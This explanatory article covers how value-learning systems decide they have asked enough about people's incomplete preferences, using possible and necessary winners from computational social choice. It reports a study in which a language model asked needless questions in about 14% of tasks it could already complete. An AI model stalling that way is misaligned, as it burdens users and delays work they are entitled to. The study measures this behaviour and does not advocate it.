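# Learning human values from incomplete preferences, and deciding when enough has been asked

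## What it means to know enough of someone's preferences

A value-learning system is an AI system that infers what people want from their answers or behaviour and acts on the result. Its record of their preferences is always incomplete, because people skip some questions and are never asked most of the others, so it has to decide whether to act on what it has or ask again. Much of the theory for that decision comes from computational social choice, a field between computer science and economics that studies voting and other ways of combining many people's preferences into one outcome. Since the early 2000s, researchers in the field have worked on how to recognise when the votes received so far settle an election.

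Suppose a group asks an AI assistant to choose an apartment for them to rent, and the assistant has everyone's rankings except for one comparison. If the same apartment is best whatever the missing answer is, the assistant has no reason to ask about that comparison. This example comes from *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave language models 4,320 tasks in which something was missing or unclear (a preference, the group's objective, or whether the constraints could be met). In half of them the model could already act. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of step in 92.57% of the tasks, but 303 of its 321 errors were in the half where it could already act. Its error rate was about 14% in that half and less than 1% in the other, where a question or a change of constraints was necessary. The wording of the prompts explains part of the gap. On a separate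 set of matched pairs of tasks, one calling for action and one not, Astra got both decisions right in 76.67% of pairs, and in 98.33% once the researchers spelled out what a response had to contain.

Needless questions burden the people who answer them. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Vote Elicitation*, list the effort people spend working out their own preferences, the overhead of communicating them, and the loss of privacy. Lu and Boutilier (2020) add that there are often so many options that ranking them all takes effort out of proportion to the stakes. But a system that stops asking too early may choose an option that one more answer would have ruled out.

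### Value learning and RLHF

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system find out what people want and pursue that, rather than a goal of its own. Researchers often model it as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for the person) that only the person knows. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the principles behind it, which are that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, that it starts out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. They also prove that when the person's judgement is fallible, a machine stays under human supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about the person's utility. Asking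 more questions may never remove that uncertainty completely. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), people probably cannot fully express their preferences about broad matters, may lack conscious access to them, and may have reasons to misreport them where interests conflict.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way of applying the idea to language models. The model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person is more likely to prefer. They then train the language model further so that its answers score well with the reward model. The picks cover a tiny part of all the pairs of answers that the model could write. The usual format also requires a pick, so a person who cannot rank the two answers has no way to say so,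 as Benavoli and colleagues point out.

### Orders, profiles and completions

An option is something a person can choose, such as an apartment, a policy or a rule for a model's behaviour. Options are called "candidates" or "alternatives" in the voting literature. A linear order ranks all the options, without ties or gaps. A partial order may leave some pairs unranked, but it must be transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it cannot contain a cycle. Transitivity reduces the number of questions needed, because the system can infer the third of those preferences from the first two.

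A profile is the collection of everyone's preferences, and a partial profile contains one partial order for each person. A completion fills in every unranked pair while respecting the comparisons already known. An aggregation rule turns a profile into a winner, a set of winners or a collective ranking. Plurality elects the option that the most people rank first. The Borda rule gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option, and elects the option with the most points. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, though some profiles have none.

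A three-option example from Lang's *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* fits the apartment search. Three people, say Ines, Jonas and Kim, are choosing between apartments A, B and C. Ines has said only that A is her favourite, and Jonas only that he prefers B to A. Kim has ranked C first, then A, then B. Ines's order has two completions, depending on how she ranks B and C. Jonas's has three, since C could go above, between or below the other two. The partial profile therefore has six completions. Lang works out the plurality and Condorcet results, and the Borda results follow from counting the points.

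| Ines | Jonas | Kim | Plurality | Borda | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | C B A | C A B | C | C | C |
| A B C | B C A | C A B | A, B, C tie | A, B, C tie | none |
| A B C | B A C | C A B | A, B, C tie | A | A |
| A C B | C B A | C A B | C | C | C |
| A C B | B C A | C A B | A, B, C tie | C | C |
| A C B | B A C | C A B | A, B, C tie | A | A |

How much the assistant needs to know depends on the voting rule. Under plurality, C wins or shares the win in all six rows, so if the group is happy with any of the tied options, it can take C without the assistant asking anything more. Under the Borda rule, the assistant needs to ask more, because C wins some rows outright and A wins others. Asking Ines whether she prefers B or C would not settle the choice, because either answer leaves a row where only A wins and a row where only C wins. Asking Jonas whether he prefers A or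 C would settle it. If he prefers A, his ranking must be B, A, C, and A wins both remaining rows. If he prefers C, then C wins or shares the win in all four remaining rows. In either case, the assistant doesn't need to know whether Ines prefers B or C.

The central idea is to stop asking when every way of filling in the missing answers leads to the same choice, whether for one person or a group. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), someone has to choose one of five objects and knows that she prefers A to the other four. Of the ten possible pairs, she can leave the six without A unranked.

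### Two reasons why a pair may be unranked

The table assumes that Ines and Jonas have complete rankings in their heads and that the assistant has not yet heard all of them. A pair that is unranked for this reason is an unasked comparison. But a pair may also be unranked because the person cannot compare the two options, which is called incomparability. This differs from indifference, where the person has compared the options and finds them equally good. Pini, Rossi and colleagues give two examples of incomparability in *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*. A reader may judge a biography and a novel by criteria too different to compare, and a buyer may be unable to rank a fast, expensive laptop against a slower, cheaper one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a weightier example, in which a person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids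 of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

Many papers use "incompleteness" only for comparisons a person hasn't been asked about, while others also use it for comparisons the person hasn't decided. Konczak and Lang, in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, call the first kind epistemic incompleteness and the second intrinsic. *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020) mentions both undecided voters and voters whose preferences others know only in part, and models them with the same partial orders. Both kinds of incompleteness appear in a system's records as a pair with no ranking.

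A system should treat a comparison it hasn't asked about differently from one where the person finds the options incomparable, because further questions can resolve only the first. If Jonas has a view about A and C, one question will reveal it. If he finds them incomparable, more questions won't produce a ranking, so a system that waits for one will never finish.

Requiring an answer makes things worse, since the system then stores a preference that the person does not have. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) illustrates this with a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. He may prefer Lisbon, he may find the cities incommensurable (not measurable on one scale) and pick arbitrarily, or he may find the choice hard at first and talk himself into a preference. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. Benavoli and colleagues add that someone who has to choose between options she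 finds incomparable may choose at random, and so reverse herself when the same pair comes up again. Her choices then look irrational in the data. A designer who takes the reversals for ordinary error might well respond, mistakenly, by collecting more picks on the same pair.

The traveller who talks himself into preferring Lisbon does not fit neatly on either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates gaps that can close in exactly one way, gaps that can close in several ways, and gaps that cannot close, and his is the second kind. Asking about such a gap produces a ranking, but the person had no settled ranking before, and a different conversation might have produced the opposite one. So even a sincere and stable answer is weaker evidence than it seems of what the person wanted beforehand.

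### From vote elicitation to partial orders

In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm studied when to stop questioning voters. They described the questioning as a tree in which each node is a question to one voter, each branch is a possible answer, and a path may end only where the answers along it determine the winner. A question could ask for a voter's whole ranking or part of it, such as the favourite. The system uses the votes already in and the number still outstanding to check whether the remaining votes could stop the leading option from winning. If they could not, it can close the poll.

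In 2005 Konczak and Lang extended the idea from missing ballots to missing comparisons. Any voter's ranking could now have gaps anywhere, as happens when a new option is added after people have voted or when a voter answers a few questions at a time. In their terms, which are still used, a possible winner is an option that wins in at least one completion of the rankings, and a necessary winner is one that wins in all of them. On their account, questioning is over when the possible winners and the necessary winners are the same options. They wrote that looking at all completions seems more suited to preferences that exist and are only partly known. If a voter refuses to compare two options, every completion ranks them anyway and so attributes to her a preference she does not have.

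Pini, Rossi, Venable and Walsh added incomparability to the model in a short 2006 paper, *Computing possible and necessary winners from incomplete partially-ordered preferences*, and treated it more fully in the 2007 paper with the laptop example. In their version, the options in an unasked pair can turn out to be ranked either way, tied or incomparable, so a completion need not be a linear order. The collective result can also leave options incomparable. A winner is therefore an undominated option, meaning that the result ranks no other option above it, and there may be several.

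The journal version, which Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2010) published under nearly the same title, illustrates this with a small example. Someone prefers A to B and finds B and C incomparable, but nobody has asked her about A and C. She cannot prefer C to A or rank them equally, because either would put C above B, which she has said are incomparable. So she either prefers A to C or finds them incomparable, and in both cases she ranks nothing above A. Her answer about B and C helps the system narrow down how she could rank A and C, and a system that forced her to choose between B and C would lose that information.

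Two questions remain about using this work in value learning. The first is when the feedback a system already has is enough for a decision, given that there are usually far too many completions to list and the answers are sometimes wrong. The second is whether people's preferences fit the model at all. The model can handle gaps if the system records them as gaps, but it can't handle a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because her answers have no completion for the test to examine.

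## Fixing the decision and recording the answers

Before a system can check the ways of filling in the missing answers, it needs to know which options people are choosing between, whose preferences count and which rule combines them. The options and the people determine the possible completions, and the rule determines which option wins in each. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers have to decide at the outset whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and cannot leave these decisions to the AI. Even if a system held a vote on whose preferences to count, someone would first have to decide who could vote. Baum notes that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

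### Options, people and rule

The list of options is sometimes obvious, as with candidates for a job, but it is less obvious for a language model. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) considers several possibilities, including a few sample answers to one prompt, every answer the model could give, and probability distributions over answers. The designer also has to decide how finely to divide the options. In the paper's example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are then listed as separate options, nobody's preference about the food changes, but the 52% split evenly between the floors and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality with 48%.

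Baum illustrates the question of who counts with a self-driving car that learns from its occupants how fast to drive. Slower driving would save energy and reduce pollution, which matters to everyone outside the car, but their preferences don't count. The car could correctly stop asking once it had complete answers from its occupants, even though most of the people affected by its driving had no say. The designer also has to fix the number of people. Lang points out that calling an option certain to win makes no sense if the set of voters can still grow. In that case, the system can only look for an option that is very likely to win.

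The apartment example showed that how much a system has to ask depends on the rule. The winner can depend on it too, even when every ranking is complete, as in Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

The Borda rule elects C. Instant runoff elects A, by repeatedly removing the option with the fewest first-place votes and passing each of those votes to the voter's next choice. Ranked pairs elects B, by working from the majority preference on each pair of options.

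Suppose that a system has asked these 23 people only for their favourites, so it knows that A has 8 first places, B has 9 and C has 6. Under plurality it can stop, because B has won. Under instant runoff C is eliminated, and the system only needs to ask the six people who chose C whether they prefer A or B. A wins if at least four of them prefer A, and exactly four do. Under the Borda rule everyone's second choice matters, and any of the three options could still win.

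Even the tie-breaking rule can change the result. In the apartment example, C won or shared the win under plurality in all six completions. If ties go to B first, then A, then C, C is no longer certain to win, because B wins every three-way tie. If Jonas then says he prefers A to C, A is certain to be the Condorcet winner and B is certain to win under plurality with this tie-break, as Lang shows. The same answers are enough to determine the winner under both criteria, but the winners are different apartments.

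A designer may be using a voting rule without having chosen one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that standard reward-model training ranks answers by their Borda scores, at least in the idealised case where comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score. If developers first reduce the votes on each pair of answers to a majority verdict, training instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win.

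### What each kind of answer reveals

A person with five options, A to E, has ten pairs to rank. One answer can give the system information about anywhere from none of these pairs to nearly all of them.

| Answer | Comparisons it yields | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|
| "I prefer A to B" | A over B | 1 |
| "My top two are A, then B" | A over B, and both over C, D and E | 7 |
| "Among A, B and C, I'd put them in that order" | A over B and C, and B over C | 3 |
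| "A gets 9, B and C get 7, D gets 4, E gets 2" | Every pair except B and C | 9 |
| "I cannot compare A and B" | None, but there is no point asking about the pair again | 0 |

A list of someone's top k options out of m yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons within the list and k(m − k) between listed and unlisted options.

Ratings yield a lot of information if the person uses the scale consistently. If B and C get equal ratings, the person may be indifferent between them, or the scale may be too coarse to show a small preference, so the cautious choice is to leave the pair unranked. Conitzer and colleagues also mention imprecise ratings, such as "between 7 and 9", which rank A above B only if A's whole range is above B's. They suggest that a language model could also turn free-form comments into a partial order, but any misreadings would then be recorded as the person's own answers.

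Long questions can discourage effort. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, cite experiments in which voters put less effort into learning the candidates' positions when there were six candidates rather than three. Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's opinions, shows each user only some of the opinions.

But answers to small questions may never provide the information the rule requires. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz prove this for plurality when the system sees how the population as a whole ranks each group of options but cannot link one person's answers to different questions. Even rankings of every group that leaves out just one option may not be enough to identify the plurality winner. In their construction with three options, half of one population ranks them A, B, C and half C, B, A, while half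 of another ranks them B, A, C and half C, A, B. A is the favourite of half the first population and of nobody in the second, but more pairwise totals would not reveal this because every pairwise question splits both populations evenly. The Borda rule needs only those totals, and it gives a three-way tie in both cases. Recording who gave each answer removes the difficulty, because one person's answers on all three pairs reveal her whole ranking.

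A system can easily fail to record the answer "I cannot compare these." In *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, Lu and Boutilier (2020) call a pair "incomparable" when the system does not yet know which option the person prefers, and they set genuine incomparability aside. A record built on their model has no place for the answer, so the system needs a separate mark for it. Such answers may matter most in moral decisions. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on kidney allocation, where people can become indecisive when their input has moral implications.

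### What transitivity adds, and what a partial order leaves out

Suppose a person prefers A to B and C to D, and the system then asks her to compare B and C. If she prefers B, her answer yields four comparisons, because A and B now both rank above C and D. Her three answers have ranked all six pairs. Lu and Boutilier's method stores, for each option, the options above and below it. When she prefers B to C, the system places B and everything above B over C and everything below C. Mistakes spread in the same way, so if she misspoke about B and C, all four comparisons could be wrong.

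Some answers do not translate into comparisons. Suppose the system first asks a person which of four apartments she ranks third, and she says C. Two of the others must be above C and one below it, but her answer doesn't determine which. The system therefore cannot add any comparisons to its partial order, which still allows all 24 rankings even though her answer leaves only six. Lu and Boutilier note that asking for the positions in order, from the top or from the bottom, avoids this problem. If A is already known to be first and B second, learning that C is third places C below both of them and above D.

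Information about a person's general outlook can have the same problem. *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (Imber, Israel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three options at points 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A voter's ideal point is somewhere between 1 and 3, and she prefers options closer to it. She could have any of four rankings, none of which puts the middle option last. No partial order allows exactly those four rankings, because the only one that allows them all is the empty order, which also allows the two rankings with the middle option last.

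Losing this kind of information leads to unnecessary questions but not to wrong decisions. The looser record includes every ranking that the answer allows, plus some that the answer rules out, so an option that wins in all of them is still certain to win.

### Four shapes of partial profile

Lang groups partial profiles by where the gaps are. In a profile with missing voters, some people have ranked every option and others have ranked none, which is common when votes arrive by email over several days. Under plurality, an option is then sure of at least a tie once its lead is as large as the number of votes still to come. In a profile with missing candidates, everyone has ranked the same options, and how they rank the rest is unknown. Truncated ballots contain only each person's top few options, while incomplete lists contain only the options each person knows, such as films they have seen.

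A truncated ballot and an incomplete list can look identical in a database. Suppose someone facing five options submits "C, then A". On a truncated ballot, the three options she left out rank below A, so her answer gives seven comparisons. On an incomplete list, those three could rank anywhere, so her answer shows only that she prefers C to A. The system therefore has to store the question along with the answer. If it treats an incomplete list as a truncated ballot, it adds six comparisons she never made and may stop asking too early. According to Lang, incomplete lists also tend to leave so much open that almost every option can still win.

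### When a new option arrives

Lang's example of missing candidates has 12 voters and three options. A has 5 first places, B has 4 and C has 3. The rule is plurality, with ties broken in the order A, B, C. Every ranking is complete, so A has won. A new option, D, then joins and comes last in the tie-break order. Nobody's ranking of A, B and C changes, so each person either keeps her old favourite or puts D first.

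| Option | First places before D | A case where B wins | A case where D wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | – | 2 | 5 |

A still wins if nobody puts D first. B wins if two, three or four of A's supporters switch to D and nobody else changes their vote. Lang gives three as the maximum, but with four switches B and D tie on four votes and B wins the tie-break. C cannot win because it loses ties to A and B, so it would need three of A's supporters and two of B's to switch, and D would then have five votes to C's three.

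C could still tie for first place, if two of A's supporters and one of B's switched and left all four options with three votes each. Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues (2011), in *New Candidates Welcome!*, give the general condition for this under plurality. If k new options join, an original option x with s(x) first places can still win or tie exactly when

k · s(x) ≥ Σ max(0, s(z) − s(x)),

where the sum runs over the original options z. The right-hand side is the number of votes that x's rivals must lose to come down to its level. Those votes all go to the new options, and none of the new options can end up with more votes than x. In Lang's example, C just meets the condition, since 3 is equal to 2 + 1. Chevaleyre and colleagues use 13 voters and scores of 6, 4 and 3. A single new option would have to take four votes there, so C is out of contention, though a second new option would bring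 it back.

The new option could win under any common rule, because everyone might rank it first. So under plurality, no original option is still certain to win, however large its lead was. The old answers are still useful, though. In Lang's example, the system can find the plurality winner by asking each of the 12 people at most one more question, which is whether she prefers D to her current favourite. But its earlier decision to stop was valid only for the original list. This is a problem with language models, because they can always write another option.

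### When the answers contradict each other

When someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the system has no completions to check. If it tracks implied comparisons, it can detect the cycle as soon as the third answer arrives, because it has already inferred that she prefers A to C. Removing any one of the answers would restore a consistent ranking, but the choice determines the winner. Removing "C over A" gives the ranking A, B, C, removing "A over B" gives B, C, A, and removing "B over C" gives C, A, B.

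The system could ask again. This assumes that the person has a settled preference but made a mistake, and that she won't just repeat her first answer from memory. Any of the three answers could be the mistake, so the system should ask about all three pairs again, not only the one that completed the cycle. If she repeats all three answers, she probably didn't make a mistake, and further questions may only push her into giving a ranking she doesn't hold.

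The system could also drop the weakest answer, as ranked pairs does for groups. Among the 23 voters, a majority prefers A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs drops the 12–11 result, which leaves the order B, C, A. One person's answers have no such margins, so the system would need another measure of strength, such as how sure she was or how often she has given the same answer. It would also have to assume that the weakest answer is the mistaken one. If that assumption is wrong, a false comparison stays in the record and may lead the system to stop on the wrong option. Discarding all three answers is safer but means asking more questions. Either way, the system has to store the person's answers separately from the comparisons it inferred, so that when it discards an answer it can also remove the comparisons that depended on it.

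A noise model keeps all three answers and treats each as imperfect evidence of underlying scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe as widely used in reward learning, the larger the gap between two options' scores, the more likely a person is to pick the higher one. Cycles will therefore occur occasionally by chance, and the system can give only a probability that an option will win. It also has to assume that the person has consistent scores and departs from them at random. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether such "true" values correspond to anything real, and whether correcting people's answers could remove valuable information or let someone discard inconvenient feedback.

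## Testing whether an option has already won

In principle, a system could list every completion and find the winner of each to check whether it has asked enough. But even five people who have said nothing about four options have 24⁵ possible completions, nearly eight million. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that reach the same conclusion without listing every completion.

### Winners and co-winners

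Write F(T) for the set of options that a rule F elects in a completion T. The set has more than one member if there is a tie. Xia and Conitzer (2011), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, distinguish options that win alone from options that may share the win:

| | In at least one completion T | In every completion T |
|---|---|---|
| F(T) contains only x | x is a possible winner | x is a necessary winner |
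| F(T) contains x, perhaps with others | x is a possible co-winner | x is a necessary co-winner |

In the apartment search, C was a necessary co-winner under plurality, because it won or tied in all six completions. It was not a necessary winner in this stricter sense, because it tied in four of them. Other papers, including those by Konczak and Lang and by Pini and colleagues, call any option in the winning set a "winner", even if it tied.

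An option is a necessary winner exactly when no other option is a possible co-winner. However, an option may not be a necessary co-winner even if no other option can win outright. Suppose one person ranks three apartments B, C, A and another ranks them C, B, A. Under plurality, B and C tie for first, so no apartment can win outright, and A still loses.

### When a certain winner ends the questioning

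Some rules always return one winner, usually because they include a tie-break. For these rules, the system can stop asking exactly when there is a necessary winner. If x wins in every completion, no further answer can change the result. If no option does, at least two completions have different winners, so the result still depends on the missing answers.

Lang notes that when a rule allows ties, whether a necessary co-winner is enough depends on the context. The group choosing an apartment could take C without further questions if any tied option would do. If the group would settle a tie by drawing lots, the system would have to keep asking, because A or B might also belong in the draw. It also has to keep asking if it must produce the full list of winners, such as a shortlist for someone else to choose from.

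In the second kind of case, Pini and colleagues, like Konczak and Lang, stop when the necessary co-winners (the options in every possible winning set) are the same as the possible co-winners (the options in at least one). They are the same only if every completion gives the same winning set. The apartment search under plurality doesn't meet this condition, because C is the only necessary co-winner but A, B and C are all possible co-winners. When a rule always returns one winner, the condition is met exactly when there is a necessary winner.

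Pini and colleagues describe how the sets of possible and necessary winners converge. At the start, every option is a possible winner and none is a necessary one. As answers arrive, each option either becomes a necessary winner or drops out. Their example uses the Pareto rule, which ranks one option above another if at least one person prefers it and everyone else prefers it too or is indifferent. One person ranks A, B, C. A second prefers A to both B and C but hasn't been asked to compare those two. A third prefers C to A and hasn't been asked about B. If the third person says he prefers A to B, everyone prefers A to B, so B drops out. The first and third people disagree about A and C, so the rule ranks neither above the other and both win. The system needed to ask only one of the three missing comparisons.

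Each answer can only remove completions. As long as the options, people and rule stay the same, a necessary winner therefore remains one, and an option that can no longer win stays ruled out.

### One person, and votes still to come

The test is simplest for one person. An option is certain to be her favourite exactly when her answers show, directly or through transitivity, that she prefers it to every other option. If they leave this open for even one rival, some completion of her preferences ranks that rival above it. Each answer can eliminate at most one option, the one she likes less, so finding her favourite among m options takes at least m − 1 answers. Always comparing her favourite so far with an option not yet compared takes exactly that many.

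For a group, Konczak and Lang give a similar test for a Condorcet winner. An option is certain to be one if, for each rival, more than half of the people are known to prefer the option to that rival. The majority can consist of different people for each rival.

Plurality has an equally short test when some people have voted and others have not. Suppose v of n people have voted and s(x) of them put option x first. Lang gives these conditions:

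- x is a necessary co-winner if s(x) ≥ max s(y) + (n − v)
- x is a possible co-winner if s(x) + (n − v) ≥ max s(y)

Here max s(y) is the most first places any rival has so far. In the worst case for x, all the remaining votes go to its strongest rival, and in the best case they all go to x. Replacing ≥ with > gives the conditions for winning outright.

Suppose 14 of 20 people have voted, with 8 votes for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. With six votes to come, B could reach 10 and win, and C could reach 8 and tie. If the next vote is for A, B can at best tie with A at 9, and C can no longer win. If the vote after that is also for A, A has won, with four people still to vote. Lang mentions polls for choosing a meeting date, where people keep every proposed date free until the result is known. They can release a date as soon as it can no longer win.

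Pini and colleagues call this coarse elicitation, because each answer is a whole vote. In fine elicitation, the system asks for single comparisons, so it may have only part of someone's ranking and must work out how the rest could affect the result.

### The test for scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each option a fixed number of points for its place in each person's ranking, and a higher place never earns fewer points than a lower one. Plurality and the Borda rule are scoring rules, with Borda points running from m − 1 for first place down to 0 for last. For any scoring rule, Xia and Conitzer's algorithm determines whether x is a necessary winner in time polynomial in the numbers of people and options.

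The algorithm handles each rival separately, because x is no longer certain to win if even one rival can catch it in one completion. It can also handle each person separately, since the totals are sums and one person's missing answers don't restrict anyone else's. For each rival w, it fills in each person's ranking in the way that helps w most against x:

1. For each person, find the options that must rank above w and the options that must rank below x, including any that follow by transitivity.
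2. If the person might prefer w to x, put w as high as possible and x as low as possible. With u options that must be above w and d that must be below x, w takes place u + 1 and x takes place m − d.
3. If the person definitely prefers x to w, put only the options that must lie between them in between. Slide this block of options up and down the ranking as far as the person's other answers allow, and choose the position where x gains the fewest points on w.
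4. Add up the points that x and w receive from everyone. If w has at least as many as x, then x is not a necessary winner. If w has more, x is not a necessary co-winner either.
5. Repeat for the next rival. If none of them catches x, then x is a necessary winner.

In step 2, raising w never conflicts with lowering x. The two could conflict only if some option had to be both above w and below x, and then x would already be above w by transitivity.

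The sliding in step 3 matters for some rules but not others. Suppose a person has said only that she prefers x to w. Under plurality, x gains a point on w if the two are first and second in her ranking, but gains nothing if a third option is first, so the worst case for x is when the pair is lower in the ranking. Under the Borda rule, the pair's position makes no difference. Each place is worth one point more than the next, so x always gains at least one point on w, plus one for each option that must lie between them.

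### A worked example with five people

Suppose five people are helping decide how an AI assistant should handle a sensitive request. The assistant could answer in full (A), answer in general terms and suggest where to get help (B), or refuse (C). Persons 1 and 2 rank the options B, A, C, and person 3 ranks them A, B, C. Person 4 has said only that she prefers B to C, and person 5 has said only that he prefers A to C. The options are scored by the Borda rule, which gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third.

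To test whether B has won, the system fills in the rankings in the way that most favours A:

| Person | Ranking most favourable to A | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B A C (complete) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | B A C (complete) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | A B C (complete) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A B C | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | A C B | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 6 |

A can beat B by 2 points, so B is not yet certain to win. To test whether A has won, the system gives person 4 the ranking B, C, A and person 5 the ranking B, A, C. B then beats A by 9 points to 5. A and B are therefore both possible winners, but neither is a necessary winner. C cannot win, because it can get at most one point each from persons 4 and 5, for a total of 2, while B always has at least 6.

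There are only nine completions here, so it is possible to check the result by listing them all. Each cell gives the winner and its lead over the runner-up:

| | Person 5: B A C | Person 5: A B C | Person 5: A C B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 4: A B C | B by 1 | A by 1 | A by 2 |
| Person 4: B A C | B by 3 | B by 1 | A and B tie |
| Person 4: B C A | B by 4 | B by 2 | B by 1 |

Now suppose the system asks person 5 to compare A and B, and he says he prefers B. He has already said he prefers A to C, so his ranking must be B, A, C. Only the first column of the table remains, and B wins by at least 1 point in every entry. The system doesn't need to ask person 4 to compare A with B or A with C, the only two of the five people's fifteen comparisons that are still unknown.

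If person 4 had said she preferred B to A, and person 5 had not been asked, only the bottom two rows would remain. B would be a necessary co-winner but not a necessary winner, because one of the six completions is a tie. Whether the system could stop would depend on how the group wanted to handle ties.

*Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* describes a shortcut that would have avoided one of these tests. Only an option with the highest best-case total can be a necessary winner. Before person 5's extra answer, A could reach at most 8 points and B could reach 9, so the system didn't need to test A. The paper also recommends testing an option against its strongest rivals first, since they are the most likely to catch up with it in points.

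Konczak and Lang had proposed a simpler test in 2005 that compares one option's lowest possible total with each rival's highest. Xia and Conitzer found a subtle mistake in the argument for it. The two totals may come from different completions, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose that person 1 still ranks the options B, A, C, that persons 2 and 3 both rank them A, B, C, and that persons 4 and 5 have said only that they prefer B to A. B's lowest total is 6, when persons 4 and 5 both put C first. A's highest total is 7, when they both put B first and A second. The simpler test therefore fails to show that B has won. But persons 4 and 5 each give B at least one point more than A, which turns B's one-point deficit among the first three people into a lead. C can get at most 4 points, so B wins in every completion.

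This mistake leads to unnecessary questions but never to a wrong decision, because an option whose worst total beats every rival's best must have won. The simpler test is also exact when everyone lists their top few options in order. Each person's list either fixes an option's place or lets it fall anywhere below the list, so one option's worst place and its rival's best place can occur in the same completion.

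### What the result guarantees

When an option passes the test, the answers so far are a certificate, or proof, that the rule would elect it however everyone finished their rankings. The system therefore doesn't need to estimate how likely each completion is. The proof also holds if people who have yet to answer do so dishonestly. Lang points out that when whole votes are missing, an option is a necessary winner exactly when the remaining voters could not defeat it even by coordinating their votes. In the five-person example, B wins however person 4 completes her ranking.

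The certificate offers no such protection against false answers already recorded. Suppose person 5's real ranking is A, B, C, but he mistakenly said he preferred B to A. If person 4's ranking is also A, B, C, then A should have won by 8 points to 7. The size of the guaranteed lead shows how much error the result could withstand. With three options under the Borda rule, one person's ranking can change the gap between two options by at most 4 points, so a guaranteed lead of 5 would survive one completely wrong ranking, but B's lead of 1 would not. Lang describes a stricter standard, the robust winner, which is an option that still wins if each person's true vote differs from the expected one by up to a set number of swaps.

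The test also assumes that people's preferences stay the same. If person 1 changes her mind next month, the certificate describes her old preferences, and the system has to run the test again. The plurality inequalities likewise assume that nobody withdraws a vote.

Transitivity matters even for pairs that nobody asked about. The system never asked person 5 to compare B and C, but inferred that he prefers B to C because he prefers B to A and A to C. Suppose he actually prefers C to B, so that his preferences form a cycle. If the Borda rule gives an option one point each time a person prefers it to another, he gives A, B and C one point each. Person 4 could then bring A level with B at 7 points each, so B would no longer be certain to win alone.

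Finally, the test assumes that everyone has a complete ranking for the system to discover. If person 4 cannot compare A and B, B still wins under any ranking we might attribute to her, so the missing preference doesn't affect the result. But if person 5 could not compare them, the choice between A and B could depend on a preference he doesn't have.

### Why nearly every option can remain possible

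The test's main weakness is that it often rules out almost no options. Lang warns that with incomplete lists almost every option can still win, and this warning applies whenever people have left a lot unanswered.

In a larger example, 45 answers rule out none of ten options under the Borda rule. Ten options form 45 pairs, and the system asks 45 people one question each, every one about a different pair. Nine of these people compare any given option X with something else. Even if all nine prefer the other option, they could still rank X second, and the remaining 36 people could rank it first. X would then have 36 × 9 + 9 × 8 = 396 points. Each other option would be above X in at most one person's ranking, so it could have no more than 9 + 44 × 8 = 361 points, and X would win. The same argument works for every option, whatever the answers were. Asking ten people about each pair instead of one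 wouldn't help, because both totals would be ten times as large.

The system therefore has to learn a good deal about each person. Kalech, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Practical voting rules with partial information*, measured how much in simulated and real votes. In their method, each voter names her favourite option, then her second favourite, and so on, and the system checks after every round whether any option has won. They also tested a version in which each voter rates her options from best to worst, so that no unrated option can score higher than her latest rating. The method reduced communication by 35% on average, and by between 18% and 52% depending on how the voters' preferences were distributed. The savings depended mainly on how similar the voters were and how much their ratings differed between options. The method guarantees the correct winner only if voters answer honestly,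 as Kalech and colleagues assume. They also cite Conitzer and Sandholm's finding that many voting rules require everyone's complete preferences in the worst case.

When the test does not find a winner, it does not show how close the system is to having one. Before person 5's last answer, B won outright in six of the nine completions and A in only two, but both counted only as possible winners. Konczak and Lang suggested counting the completions in which each option wins, as a middle way between possible and necessary winners, but expected this to be much harder to compute.

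## How hard the test is to compute

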